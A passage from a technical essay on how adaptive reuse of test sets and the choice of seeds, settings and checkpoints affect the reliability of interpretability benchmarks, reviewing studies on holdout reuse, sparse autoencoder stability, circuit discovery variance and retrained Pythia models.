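Statisticians can correct for choosing the best of 20 settings if they know that there were 20 and that the developer fixed them in advance. But real development is adaptive, meaning that the result of one test influences what the developer tries next, so 20 reported settings may come at the end of a long search.

The theory for this situation comes from machine learning research on testing classifiers with a holdout set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the two standard rates. If k classifiers are fixed before anyone sees the n test examples, the largest error in their measured accuracies is on the order of √(log k / n). If each classifier can depend on earlier scores, even a simple strategy can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). For 1,000 classifiers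 and 50,000 examples, these rates are 0.012 and 0.14, ignoring constants.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how easily an analyst can overfit to a holdout set by reusing it. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label were large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then combined the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, which had a measured accuracy of over 63% on the same holdout set.

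The analyst used a common procedure and never trained directly on the holdout labels. But each chosen attribute had a small accidental correlation with those labels, about 0.015 on average by a rough calculation. Five hundred of these correlations, all in the same direction, are enough to explain the 63%. An interpretability developer does something similar when they check a layer, then a threshold, then an ablation type on GPT-2 Small, and keep each change that helps.

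Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to the holdout data. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout data only through the algorithm. When the analyst submits a classifier, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the random-label experiment, this prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

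*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions: release a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeat that best score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a competitor can see at most about 100 improvements, even after a million submissions. This leaves relatively few ways the competition can unfold, so a test set of moderate size can give accurate scores for all of them. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

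Blum and Hardt tested the rule by attacking a leaderboard with random guesses. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps the lists that are right at least half the time, and takes a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard that used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels, the vote's score rose steadily with the number of submissions, although it was no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder showed only a small bias, even when Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

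Neither remedy transfers directly to a benchmark with a single public checkpoint, because both rely on hiding the test data and limiting what competitors can learn about it. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small and score a method on it as often as they like, so a leaderboard can limit feedback about its private sentences but not about the model.

Both remedies also need many independent test examples, and for a general claim about methods, the independent examples are checkpoints. Blum and Hardt give the standard bound for the simplest case, in which someone fixes k classifiers in advance. The probability that any measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

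2k exp(−2ε²n)

With one method, one checkpoint and an allowed error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the probability of a larger error is 1.21. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error within 0.1 with 95% confidence would require 185 checkpoints. That is a worst case, because the bound allows scores to vary over the whole scale. If the standard deviation between checkpoints is 0.03, far fewer are enough.

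Applying the Ladder to sentences from one checkpoint wouldn't prevent overfitting to that checkpoint. In the version Blum and Hardt recommend for real competitions, the margin is the standard error of the difference between two submissions, calculated from the test examples. With the invented numbers above and 100,000 sentences, the margin would be 0.0016, so the Ladder would accept an improvement of 0.037 that exists only on that checkpoint.

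### The evidence from ImageNet

There is good evidence that the harm from adaptive reuse is much milder in practice than in the theory's worst case. Researchers competed on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. If reuse were as harmful as the theory allows, much of their progress should have been illusory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected and labelled new images by repeating the original procedures, then ran existing classifiers on them.

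Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet, one of the oldest networks they tested, was 64th on the old ImageNet images and 64th on the new ones. The classifier that had been first came third, and the one that had been fourth came first. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

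L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S is the old test set, D is the population of images it came from, and the primes mark the new versions. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test images. The second comes from any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling error, which was too small to explain the drop.

To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared older classifiers with newer ones. The newer classifiers had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so adaptation should have made their gains smaller on the new images. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The method of selecting images also mattered: when they used only the images that human annotators had most consistently matched to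 the category, ImageNet accuracy rose by 2 points instead of falling by 12. They concluded that the new images were probably just harder.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation might have inflated every classifier's score by roughly the same amount, which their comparison could not detect. Ruling this out requires new test data from exactly the same population. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports that a later study had such data for about a hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had also found little sign of it in the one Kaggle competition they examined, which had 1,785 valid submissions.

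There are several plausible reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues suggest that standard training may produce too narrow a range of classifiers for much overfitting to occur. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar classifiers benefit from the same lucky test images, so choosing the one with the best score inflates that score only slightly.

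This is the best argument against worrying about reused benchmarks. It is fairly convincing for reused sentences, and it fits the evidence from MIB, where the baselines' scores on IOI barely changed between the public and private sentences. It is much weaker for a single reused checkpoint, because there are no other checkpoints to average out its peculiarities. The ImageNet test set that most researchers used, by contrast, contains 50,000 images, so if a classifier happens to suit a few hundred of them, the rest still determine most of its score. Even without allowing for similarity between classifiers, Mania and colleagues calculate that a test set of this size is enough to measure 257,397 classifiers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if researchers fix the classifiers in advance.

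Recht and colleagues ran frozen classifiers on new images, which in interpretability is most like testing a finished circuit on new sentences. They didn't test whether the procedures that produced the classifiers would rank the same way after training on different images. Running an interpretability method on a new checkpoint is closer to that experiment, because the method has to produce a new circuit or SAE. Recht and colleagues do cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues that retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that the better ones usually stayed better. This gives the objection some support, although the retraining didn't start from new random weights.

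Rankings are also more likely to hold when the true differences are large, as they were among the ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%. If method A in the invented example were better by 0.1 instead of 0.01, one checkpoint with 1,000 inputs would give the wrong order only about 0.2% of the time. A single checkpoint is therefore enough to distinguish a useful method from a nearly useless one if t is as small as 0.03, but it is much less suitable for ranking the leading methods on a mature leaderboard. Several of the best CMD scores for IOI on GPT-2 Small differ by only 0.01.

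Many circuit methods are variants of attribution patching, and this similarity may partly protect interpretability benchmarks from overfitting. If the interactions of the 20 settings in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.8, the best setting would look only 0.017 better than it is, instead of 0.037. But the protection is weakest when the methods work differently, because settings of the same method resemble each other more than they resemble a rival method. Recht and colleagues saw no fall among classifiers comparable to IPE's between GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, although those two models differ in much more than their seeds.

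The ImageNet results show that worst-case theory poorly predicts how much overfitting occurs, so we can't conclude from the formulas that current interpretability rankings are wrong. If t were 0.003 instead of 0.03, one checkpoint with 100,000 inputs would rank the two methods correctly more than 99% of the time, and most of the statistical objection would disappear.

### One model or a population of models

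Another defence of testing on a single checkpoint is that sometimes only one checkpoint matters. Trott borrows terms from psychology to distinguish two kinds of claim. An idiographic claim describes an individual case, such as which heads copy names in GPT-2 Small. A nomothetic claim is meant to hold generally, for example that language models of a certain kind contain heads that copy names. Trott discusses claims about circuits, but the distinction applies equally to claims about methods. "This method found a faithful circuit in this model" is idiographic, and "this method finds faithful circuits" is nomothetic.

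Suppose a company wants to know whether its deployed model uses a customer's nationality when it decides on loans. That model is the whole population. The quantity of interest is d + g_s for that model, so g_s is part of the answer rather than a source of error. If d is 0.01 and g_s is −0.03, method B is better for this audit, even though A is better on average. Testing on more inputs helps, because the only remaining error comes from sampling inputs. It is also good practice to tune thresholds and layers to this model, as long as the auditor checks the result on inputs not used for tuning.

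The defence is sound for the finding, but the auditor also needs a reason to trust the method. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a deployed model in advance. The auditor can measure an explanation's faithfulness directly, but that doesn't show the explanation is right, because several incompatible circuits may be equally faithful. The remaining reason to trust the method is mostly its success on other models, so a benchmark result on GPT-2 Small supports the audit only if the method's performance carries over to the deployed model.

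Even an auditor with one model may need a second set of weights as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model from Google, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on its activations predicted whether a review was positive better than one would expect from an untrained network. They recommend running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the target model and checking whether the trained model gives a clearly stronger result. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. It can show that a finding has little to do with training, but not whether a method works on other trained models.

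Deployed models also change. Trott quotes Olah and colleagues (2020), who wrote that if circuits mostly don't recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Automated methods could analyse each new version from scratch, but Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other to make sense of the results. For benchmarks, a more direct answer is that automation removes the need for a circuit to carry over to the next version but makes it more important that the method does, because nobody will be checking each circuit by hand.

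Most papers that introduce a method make general claims, at least implicitly. Few readers would care about a new circuit-finding method if it worked only on GPT-2 Small. Trott argues that interpretability as a whole aims at general claims, so researchers need to state which population of models they mean. He describes a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, any of which can vary. The narrowest useful population is models with the same architecture and data but different seeds. A claim about language models in general needs a much broader population, and public models are not a random sample of it, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

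The value of t depends on which population of checkpoints a claim covers. Suppose the interaction variance in the first example, 0.0009, consists of 0.0003 from differences between seeds and 0.0006 from differences between training recipes. Averaging over ten seeds of a single recipe divides only the 0.0003 by ten. With 1,000 inputs per checkpoint, the worse method still wins with probability 0.35, compared with 0.38 for one checkpoint and 0.18 for ten checkpoints drawn from the whole population. If the claim is limited to that one recipe, the 0.0006 no longer counts as error, and the ten seeds are the right sample.

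## Running a method again on the same model

Training ten new copies of a target model takes a lot of compute, whereas running a method ten times on an existing model usually takes much less. These reruns show how much a result depends on the method seed, the sampled inputs and the settings. Suppose each run adds its own random error, with a standard deviation of w, to the measured difference between two methods. Averaging m runs on one checkpoint then gives a variance of

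t² + w²/m

where t is again the standard deviation of the method-by-checkpoint interaction. More runs shrink only the second term, so they can't show whether a ranking would hold on other weights. They can show that it doesn't hold even on the original ones.

Rerunning a method on the same model can change the explanation, its score, or the ranking of methods. Researchers have measured the first two much more often than changes in ranking.

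### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

To compare two SAEs, researchers need a rule for when two features are the same. Features have no natural order, so the 12th feature in one SAE may correspond to the 9,000th in another. Paulo and Belrose pair every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They do this once with the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and once with the decoder vectors, which write them back into the activations. A feature counts as shared if it is paired with the same feature both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

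By this rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. The 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with four times as many features. On Pythia 160M alone, larger SAEs also shared a smaller fraction of their features. Longer training increased the overlap.

Features that appear in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One SAE had a feature for articles and other common words in legal text, and its written explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 in an automatic test of quality. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and their similarity was only 0.27. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, an average of about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

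Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. They required only the decoder vectors to match, again with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. The model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ from those of Paulo and Belrose, so the 75% is not directly comparable with their 42% or 30%.

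Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by disabling either stable or unstable features, then measuring how well the SAE rebuilt the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word from the rebuilt ones. Unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers disabled four unstable features for every stable one. Disabling the stable features still did much more damage. But a rarely active feature may be the one a researcher is looking for.

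The decoder vectors of the unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable features and lie in a similar region in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues use an artificial example to show how the region can recur when the features don't. They generated activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Many different sets of vectors can span the same plane, so SAEs trained from different seeds learned different sets. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. They caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

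Stability also depends on how the SAE keeps most of its features inactive. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, and its training penalises the total activation. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. The measurements by Gerasimov and colleagues are consistent with this. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

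| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

With about 60 active features, TopK has the best reconstruction of the three and the worst stability. The last two SAEs tie on reconstruction, but the TopK one has three times the share of unstable features. A benchmark that trains one SAE of each type can measure reconstruction but not stability, so it would favour TopK over ReLU without showing that TopK is less stable. More training doesn't remove the instability. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable, and that share had nearly levelled off.

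### Circuits from resampled inputs

The results of circuit methods depend on which sentences a researcher uses. Méloux and colleagues traced this dependence to the scores of individual connections in GPT-2 small. They measured each connection's effect with exact patching and found that the standard deviation across sentences was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, which only estimates the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

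Averaging over 100 sentences would reduce these errors to roughly 5% and 10% of the mean. Even errors this small can move many connections into or out of the circuit, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and the circuit contains only those that score above some cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then ran attribution patching with integrated gradients on 100 resampled datasets for each model and task. Besides IOI, they used subject-verb agreement, where the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural noun, and Greater-Than, where it has to complete a year so that it is later than the year given in the prompt. The average overlap reported earlier was 0.561, but overlap differed widely between models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, and its standard deviation measures how much it varied between datasets.

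| Model | Task | Overlap | Circuit error | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

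On Greater-Than, the circuit changed far more between runs than its error did. An overlap of 0.33 means that two circuits of equal size share about half of their connections, yet the error stayed close to 0.21. Someone who saw only the error would think the method had found much the same circuit each time. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the method returned the same circuit every time, so the variation in its error must have come from the inputs used for scoring.

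The result for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI is harder to interpret. The circuits disagree with the full model on two thirds of the inputs, so they are poor explanations even if they are stable.

Resampling may also exaggerate the instability. It repeats some sentences and leaves out others, so a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original sentences on average. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead, the average overlap was 0.79. But the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI was also much lower, at 0.15 instead of 0.66. Missing sentences seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way.

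### A partial remedy, and a problem it doesn't solve

Some of this variation comes from how a method estimates the effect of a connection. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a more careful estimate called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like attribution patching with integrated gradients, it moves the input from the counterfactual to the original sentence in K small steps. At each step, it measures the slope of the output score m with respect to an activation a. The two methods combine these slopes differently:

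integrated gradients = (a_K − a_0) × average of the K slopes

CEAP = Σ slope_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Integrated gradients gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. In a made-up example with two steps, the activation stays at 0 during the first step, where the slope is 4, and rises to 1 during the second, where the slope is 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 × (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, although the slope of 4 applied only while the activation wasn't moving. CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is the activation's actual effect.

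Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while integrated gradients may not. A transformer adds the outputs of its components, but later components transform the sum, so the proof doesn't cover the whole network.

CEAP was tested on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. For each task, four sets of 1,000 sentences were drawn from about 10,000, and the resulting circuits were compared. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than those from integrated gradients did, or about as much, and were about equally faithful. A leaderboard that records only faithfulness would therefore not show CEAP's greater stability.

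CEAP doesn't help when the wording of the task changes. Wu and colleagues took subject-verb agreement sentences from several templates and, in GPT-2 small, found a circuit for each sentence separately. The circuits formed two groups that had almost no connections in common, though circuits within a group overlapped substantially. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

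That conclusion may be too strong. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for IOI and Greater-Than, the average overlap was about 0.80. But they averaged over the dataset before selecting a circuit, which probably hides differences between sentences. They also didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues show a clear split. Together, the studies suggest that a dataset can have a fairly stable average circuit even if the model processes some of its sentences differently. More runs on the same mixture of templates would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal those differences.

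Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have very few non-zero weights, which other researchers had designed to have simpler circuits. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser. But the overlap between unrelated tasks also rose, to about the same level as the overlap between templates on one of the two tasks tested. The models may have reused the same components regardless of the task.

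### Different settings, similar scores

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven combinations of attribution formula, patching rule and averaging rule. They measured how much each resulting circuit overlapped with the median circuit, the most central of the seven.

For Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 connections and an error of 0.19. It was found using attribution patching with integrated gradients, summing the scores and replacing activations with averages. Taking the median of the scores instead, and patching with counterfactual activations, gave a circuit with 10 connections and an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their different sizes explain part of this low figure, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained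 all of the smaller one, but seven of the smaller circuit's ten connections were not in the larger one.

On IOI, a circuit with nine connections and a median circuit with six shared only one connection, an overlap of 0.071. Both had an error of 0.69. This is weaker evidence that different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well, because neither explains it well.

Six of the seven settings had errors of 0.19 or 0.20 on Greater-Than, so the error gives almost no reason to prefer one of them over another. The seventh, which replaced activations with averages calculated separately for each position in the sentence, had an error of 0.41. A developer who tried all seven and reported the one with the lowest error would have a barely lower error than most of the others gave, but would have presented one of several very different circuits as the result.

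The circuits did have some connections in common. In a larger experiment on Greater-Than with GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's connections appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so overlap could be low even if a few important connections recur reliably, because many minor ones change. This would resemble the pattern Gerasimov and colleagues found in SAEs, where the recurring features also account for most of what the SAE does.

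### When only the score is unstable

A score can also vary widely when nothing is wrong with the explanation. If the full model hardly distinguishes between the original sentence and its counterfactual, the denominator in the faithfulness formula is close to zero, so a small discrepancy produces a very large ratio.

Wu and colleagues examined a sentence where this happened. They measured unfaithfulness as the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is perfect. A circuit with 31 connections scored 0.27, but adding more connections raised the score to about 80. Across sentences, extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's effect was small. The difference between the circuit's and the model's outputs, before any division, tended to be smaller on those sentences.

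This may explain the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues found for some prompts, and it is another reason to average before dividing.

### Automatic scores for feature explanations

Language models often both write and score the explanations of SAE features. To test how repeatable the scores are, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varies one part of this process at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples that activate a feature, the model that writes the explanation, or the wording of the explanation. The tests use SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss language model.

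One of their four measures, detection, asks a language model to use the explanation to predict which texts activate the feature. Another, simulation, asks it to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token. For each measure, van der Ben and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score in each run, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Changing only the random draw of examples on Pythia-160M gave an ICC of 0.18 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. Changing only the model that wrote the explanations, from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini, gave 0.75 for detection and 0.57 for simulation. The choice of examples therefore affected the scores of individual features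 much more than the choice of explainer did.

The averages were more stable. Over four collections of texts, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. But the ten highest-scoring features on one collection overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who uses the scores to choose features for further study could get a completely different list after a rerun.

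Even precise scores can have a low ICC if all the features are about equally easy to explain, because there is then little variance between them. That would be another reason not to read much into a feature's rank.

It is less clear whether the ranking of SAE types would change. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while SAE type accounted for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to SAE type if they use only one collection of texts and one draw.

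This is convincing when two papers use different pipelines, because a change of texts can shift the average for every feature, but less so for a benchmark that puts every SAE through the same pipeline. The 59% refers to noise in the scores of individual features. If that noise is independent, averaging over 250 features divides its standard deviation by about 16, which may be enough to reveal a modest difference between types.

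The largest difference between types on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation. With 100 to 267 features in each sample, that is at least three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The same two types differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on another measure, so their order depends on the choice of measure. Because van der Ben and colleagues held the pipeline fixed, their comparison doesn't measure how often a new draw would reverse the order.

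Features can also have good explanations without being stable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features reappeared across seeds, yet the features' automatic explanations could still score highly. An explanation score from a single seed could therefore make a method look successful on a network that has learned nothing.

### Thirty seeds as a pool of candidates

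Running a method with many seeds doesn't always measure how much the seed matters. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used 30 seeds to produce many circuits for the same task. In one experiment, each seed determined a random edit that replaced some components of a known circuit with the same number of others. In another, they ran four discovery methods with 30 seeds on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits. Each seed came with 100 prompts for finding the circuit, so these runs don't separate randomness inside the method from the effect of the prompts.

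They wanted to know whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of the same size, so they compared the circuits with one another instead of estimating how much each method's score varies between seeds. Their counts do show that the seed can change which circuit a method returns. On IOI, every method returned a different circuit for each of the 30 seeds. On a task where GPT-2 small completes acronyms, attribution patching with integrated gradients returned only four different circuits. The acronym circuits have far fewer ways to differ because they contain just eight attention heads, compared with 963 connections for IOI. Two IOI circuits also count as different if they differ by a single connection.

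Geng and colleagues judged which circuit in each pair was better by testing both on new prompts. On most tasks, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. On the four tasks with ordinary language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, it did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. This difference is modest, and with only 100 test prompts, sampling error could explain some of the reversals.

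It probably doesn't account for all of them. Geng and colleagues selected 100 reversals that appeared on two separate sets of prompts and involved a loss of at least 0.5 points. The faithfulness test replaces activations outside the circuit, which also changes the circuit's inputs. When the researchers restored some of the full model's original activations, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96 of the 100 cases, so the replacement activations had helped the worse circuit win in those cases.

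### How choosing the best seed becomes tuning

Suppose one team runs its method with ten seeds and submits its highest score, while a rival team runs its own method once. If the methods are equally good and their scores vary independently in the same way, each of the 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The first team has ten of them, so it has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

Picking the best seed, like picking the best of 20 settings, can give a method an advantage that outweighs a real difference in quality. If the team's paper mentions only the winning seed, readers can't tell that the team tried others.

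Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to explain one particular model can reasonably run a method 30 times, keep the best circuit and check it on new inputs. Its lead over the other circuits may shrink on those inputs, but it may still be a better circuit for that model. The procedure is then "run 30 times and keep the best", so a fair comparison would give every other method 30 runs too. Presenting the best run as the method's usual performance is misleading. Choosing the best run by faithfulness also sometimes means keeping the worse circuit, according to the results from Geng and colleagues.

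A lucky seed is also less likely than a well-chosen threshold to work on another model. Two similar models may have effects of similar sizes, so the same threshold could suit both. But a seed only fixes a sequence of random numbers, and there is little reason to expect a sequence that worked well on one set of weights to work well on another.

Requiring everyone to use the same seed doesn't solve the problem, because developers can still choose settings that happen to work well with that seed. A shared seed also doesn't create a paired comparison the way using the same sentences does, because two methods may use the same random numbers for different purposes, so a seed that helps one may hurt the other.

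A method for choosing features from a public SAE collection could also become tuned to the features that one seed produced, even if its developers never changed a seed themselves. The Gemma Scope SAEs in MIB, for example, all share one seed. Training a second set of SAEs on the same Gemma model with a different seed would test this.

None of these studies documents a team submitting its best seed, so it is unclear how often this affects published rankings. Averaging over several method seeds would remove most of the advantage of doing so.

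## Retraining the same model with a new seed

Researchers need retrained variants of a model to test whether a benchmark score would hold on other weights. The simplest kind of variant changes only the training seed. Several small language models now have such variants. Researchers have used them mainly to study what recurs inside the networks across seeds, and much less to compare interpretability methods.

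### The PolyPythias models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 new training runs to Pythia, a family of language models with public weights and training data. The runs use nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. With the original runs, there are ten models per size. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps and has 154 saved checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished model.

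The seed changes both the starting weights and the training data. The training code shuffles the documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produces different sequences in a different order. If two models trained with different seeds behave differently, either the starting weights or the data could be the cause.

Among other suites, MultiBERTs contains 25 versions of BERT-base trained with different seeds, and Karamcheti and colleagues trained five versions each of two sizes of GPT-2. Another group trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but did not publish the checkpoints. Evidence from retrained language models therefore comes almost entirely from models much smaller than those in commercial use.

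Models of the same size trained with different seeds have similar average accuracy on standard question sets, but their individual answers vary much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between such models' multiple-choice answers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. For two models that choose each of four options equally often, this means giving the same answer to about five questions in eight. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a retrained model behaves like the original, and have to check that it performs the task before applying a method to explain how.

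Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for outliers, meaning models whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, both with 410 million weights, and these were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss. A benchmark based on one of the ten 410M models, chosen at random, would have a 20% chance of using an outlier. With three models, the chance of including at least one would be 53%.

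The researchers trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers' scores rose at similar times and to similar levels across seeds. This shows that the models hold the same information, though different components may carry it in each model.

### When and where attention heads form

Trott looked at individual components. He used the nine new seeds at four of the sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), 36 models in all, to study what he calls 1-back heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. He chose them because they are simple and probably useful to any model that predicts the next word, so if nothing about them recurred across seeds, there would be little hope for more complicated mechanisms. For each head h, he measured

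R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the previous token, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. Trott calculated this for every head at 16 checkpoints, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and followed the highest score in each model.

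In all four model sizes, 1-back attention began to rise sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step, not size or seed, explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher peaks.

Growth curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The curves' common starting point is better evidence of regularity than these correlations, because any two curves that stay low and then rise once will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, so later differences have little effect on the correlations.

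The position of the heads was less regular. Even in the smallest model, the layer depended on the seed, and across sizes 1-back attention showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. When Trott measured 1-back attention relative to the attention a head pays to the current token, the results on position changed but the results on timing did not. He didn't disable any heads, so the study shows which tokens the heads attend to but not whether the models use the heads in the same way.

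Two other studies also found differences between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examined heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, and repeated the analysis on nine seeds of Pythia-14M. According to a summary in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the layers of the most important heads varied between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked how attention heads developed in four seeds of a small model. The curves had fairly consistent shapes across seeds, and the largest differences appeared once the curves began to separate. The researchers studied only the first seed closely and say they don't know what caused the differences in the others.

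### The same circuit from different heads

A job can also move between heads during a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each of four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

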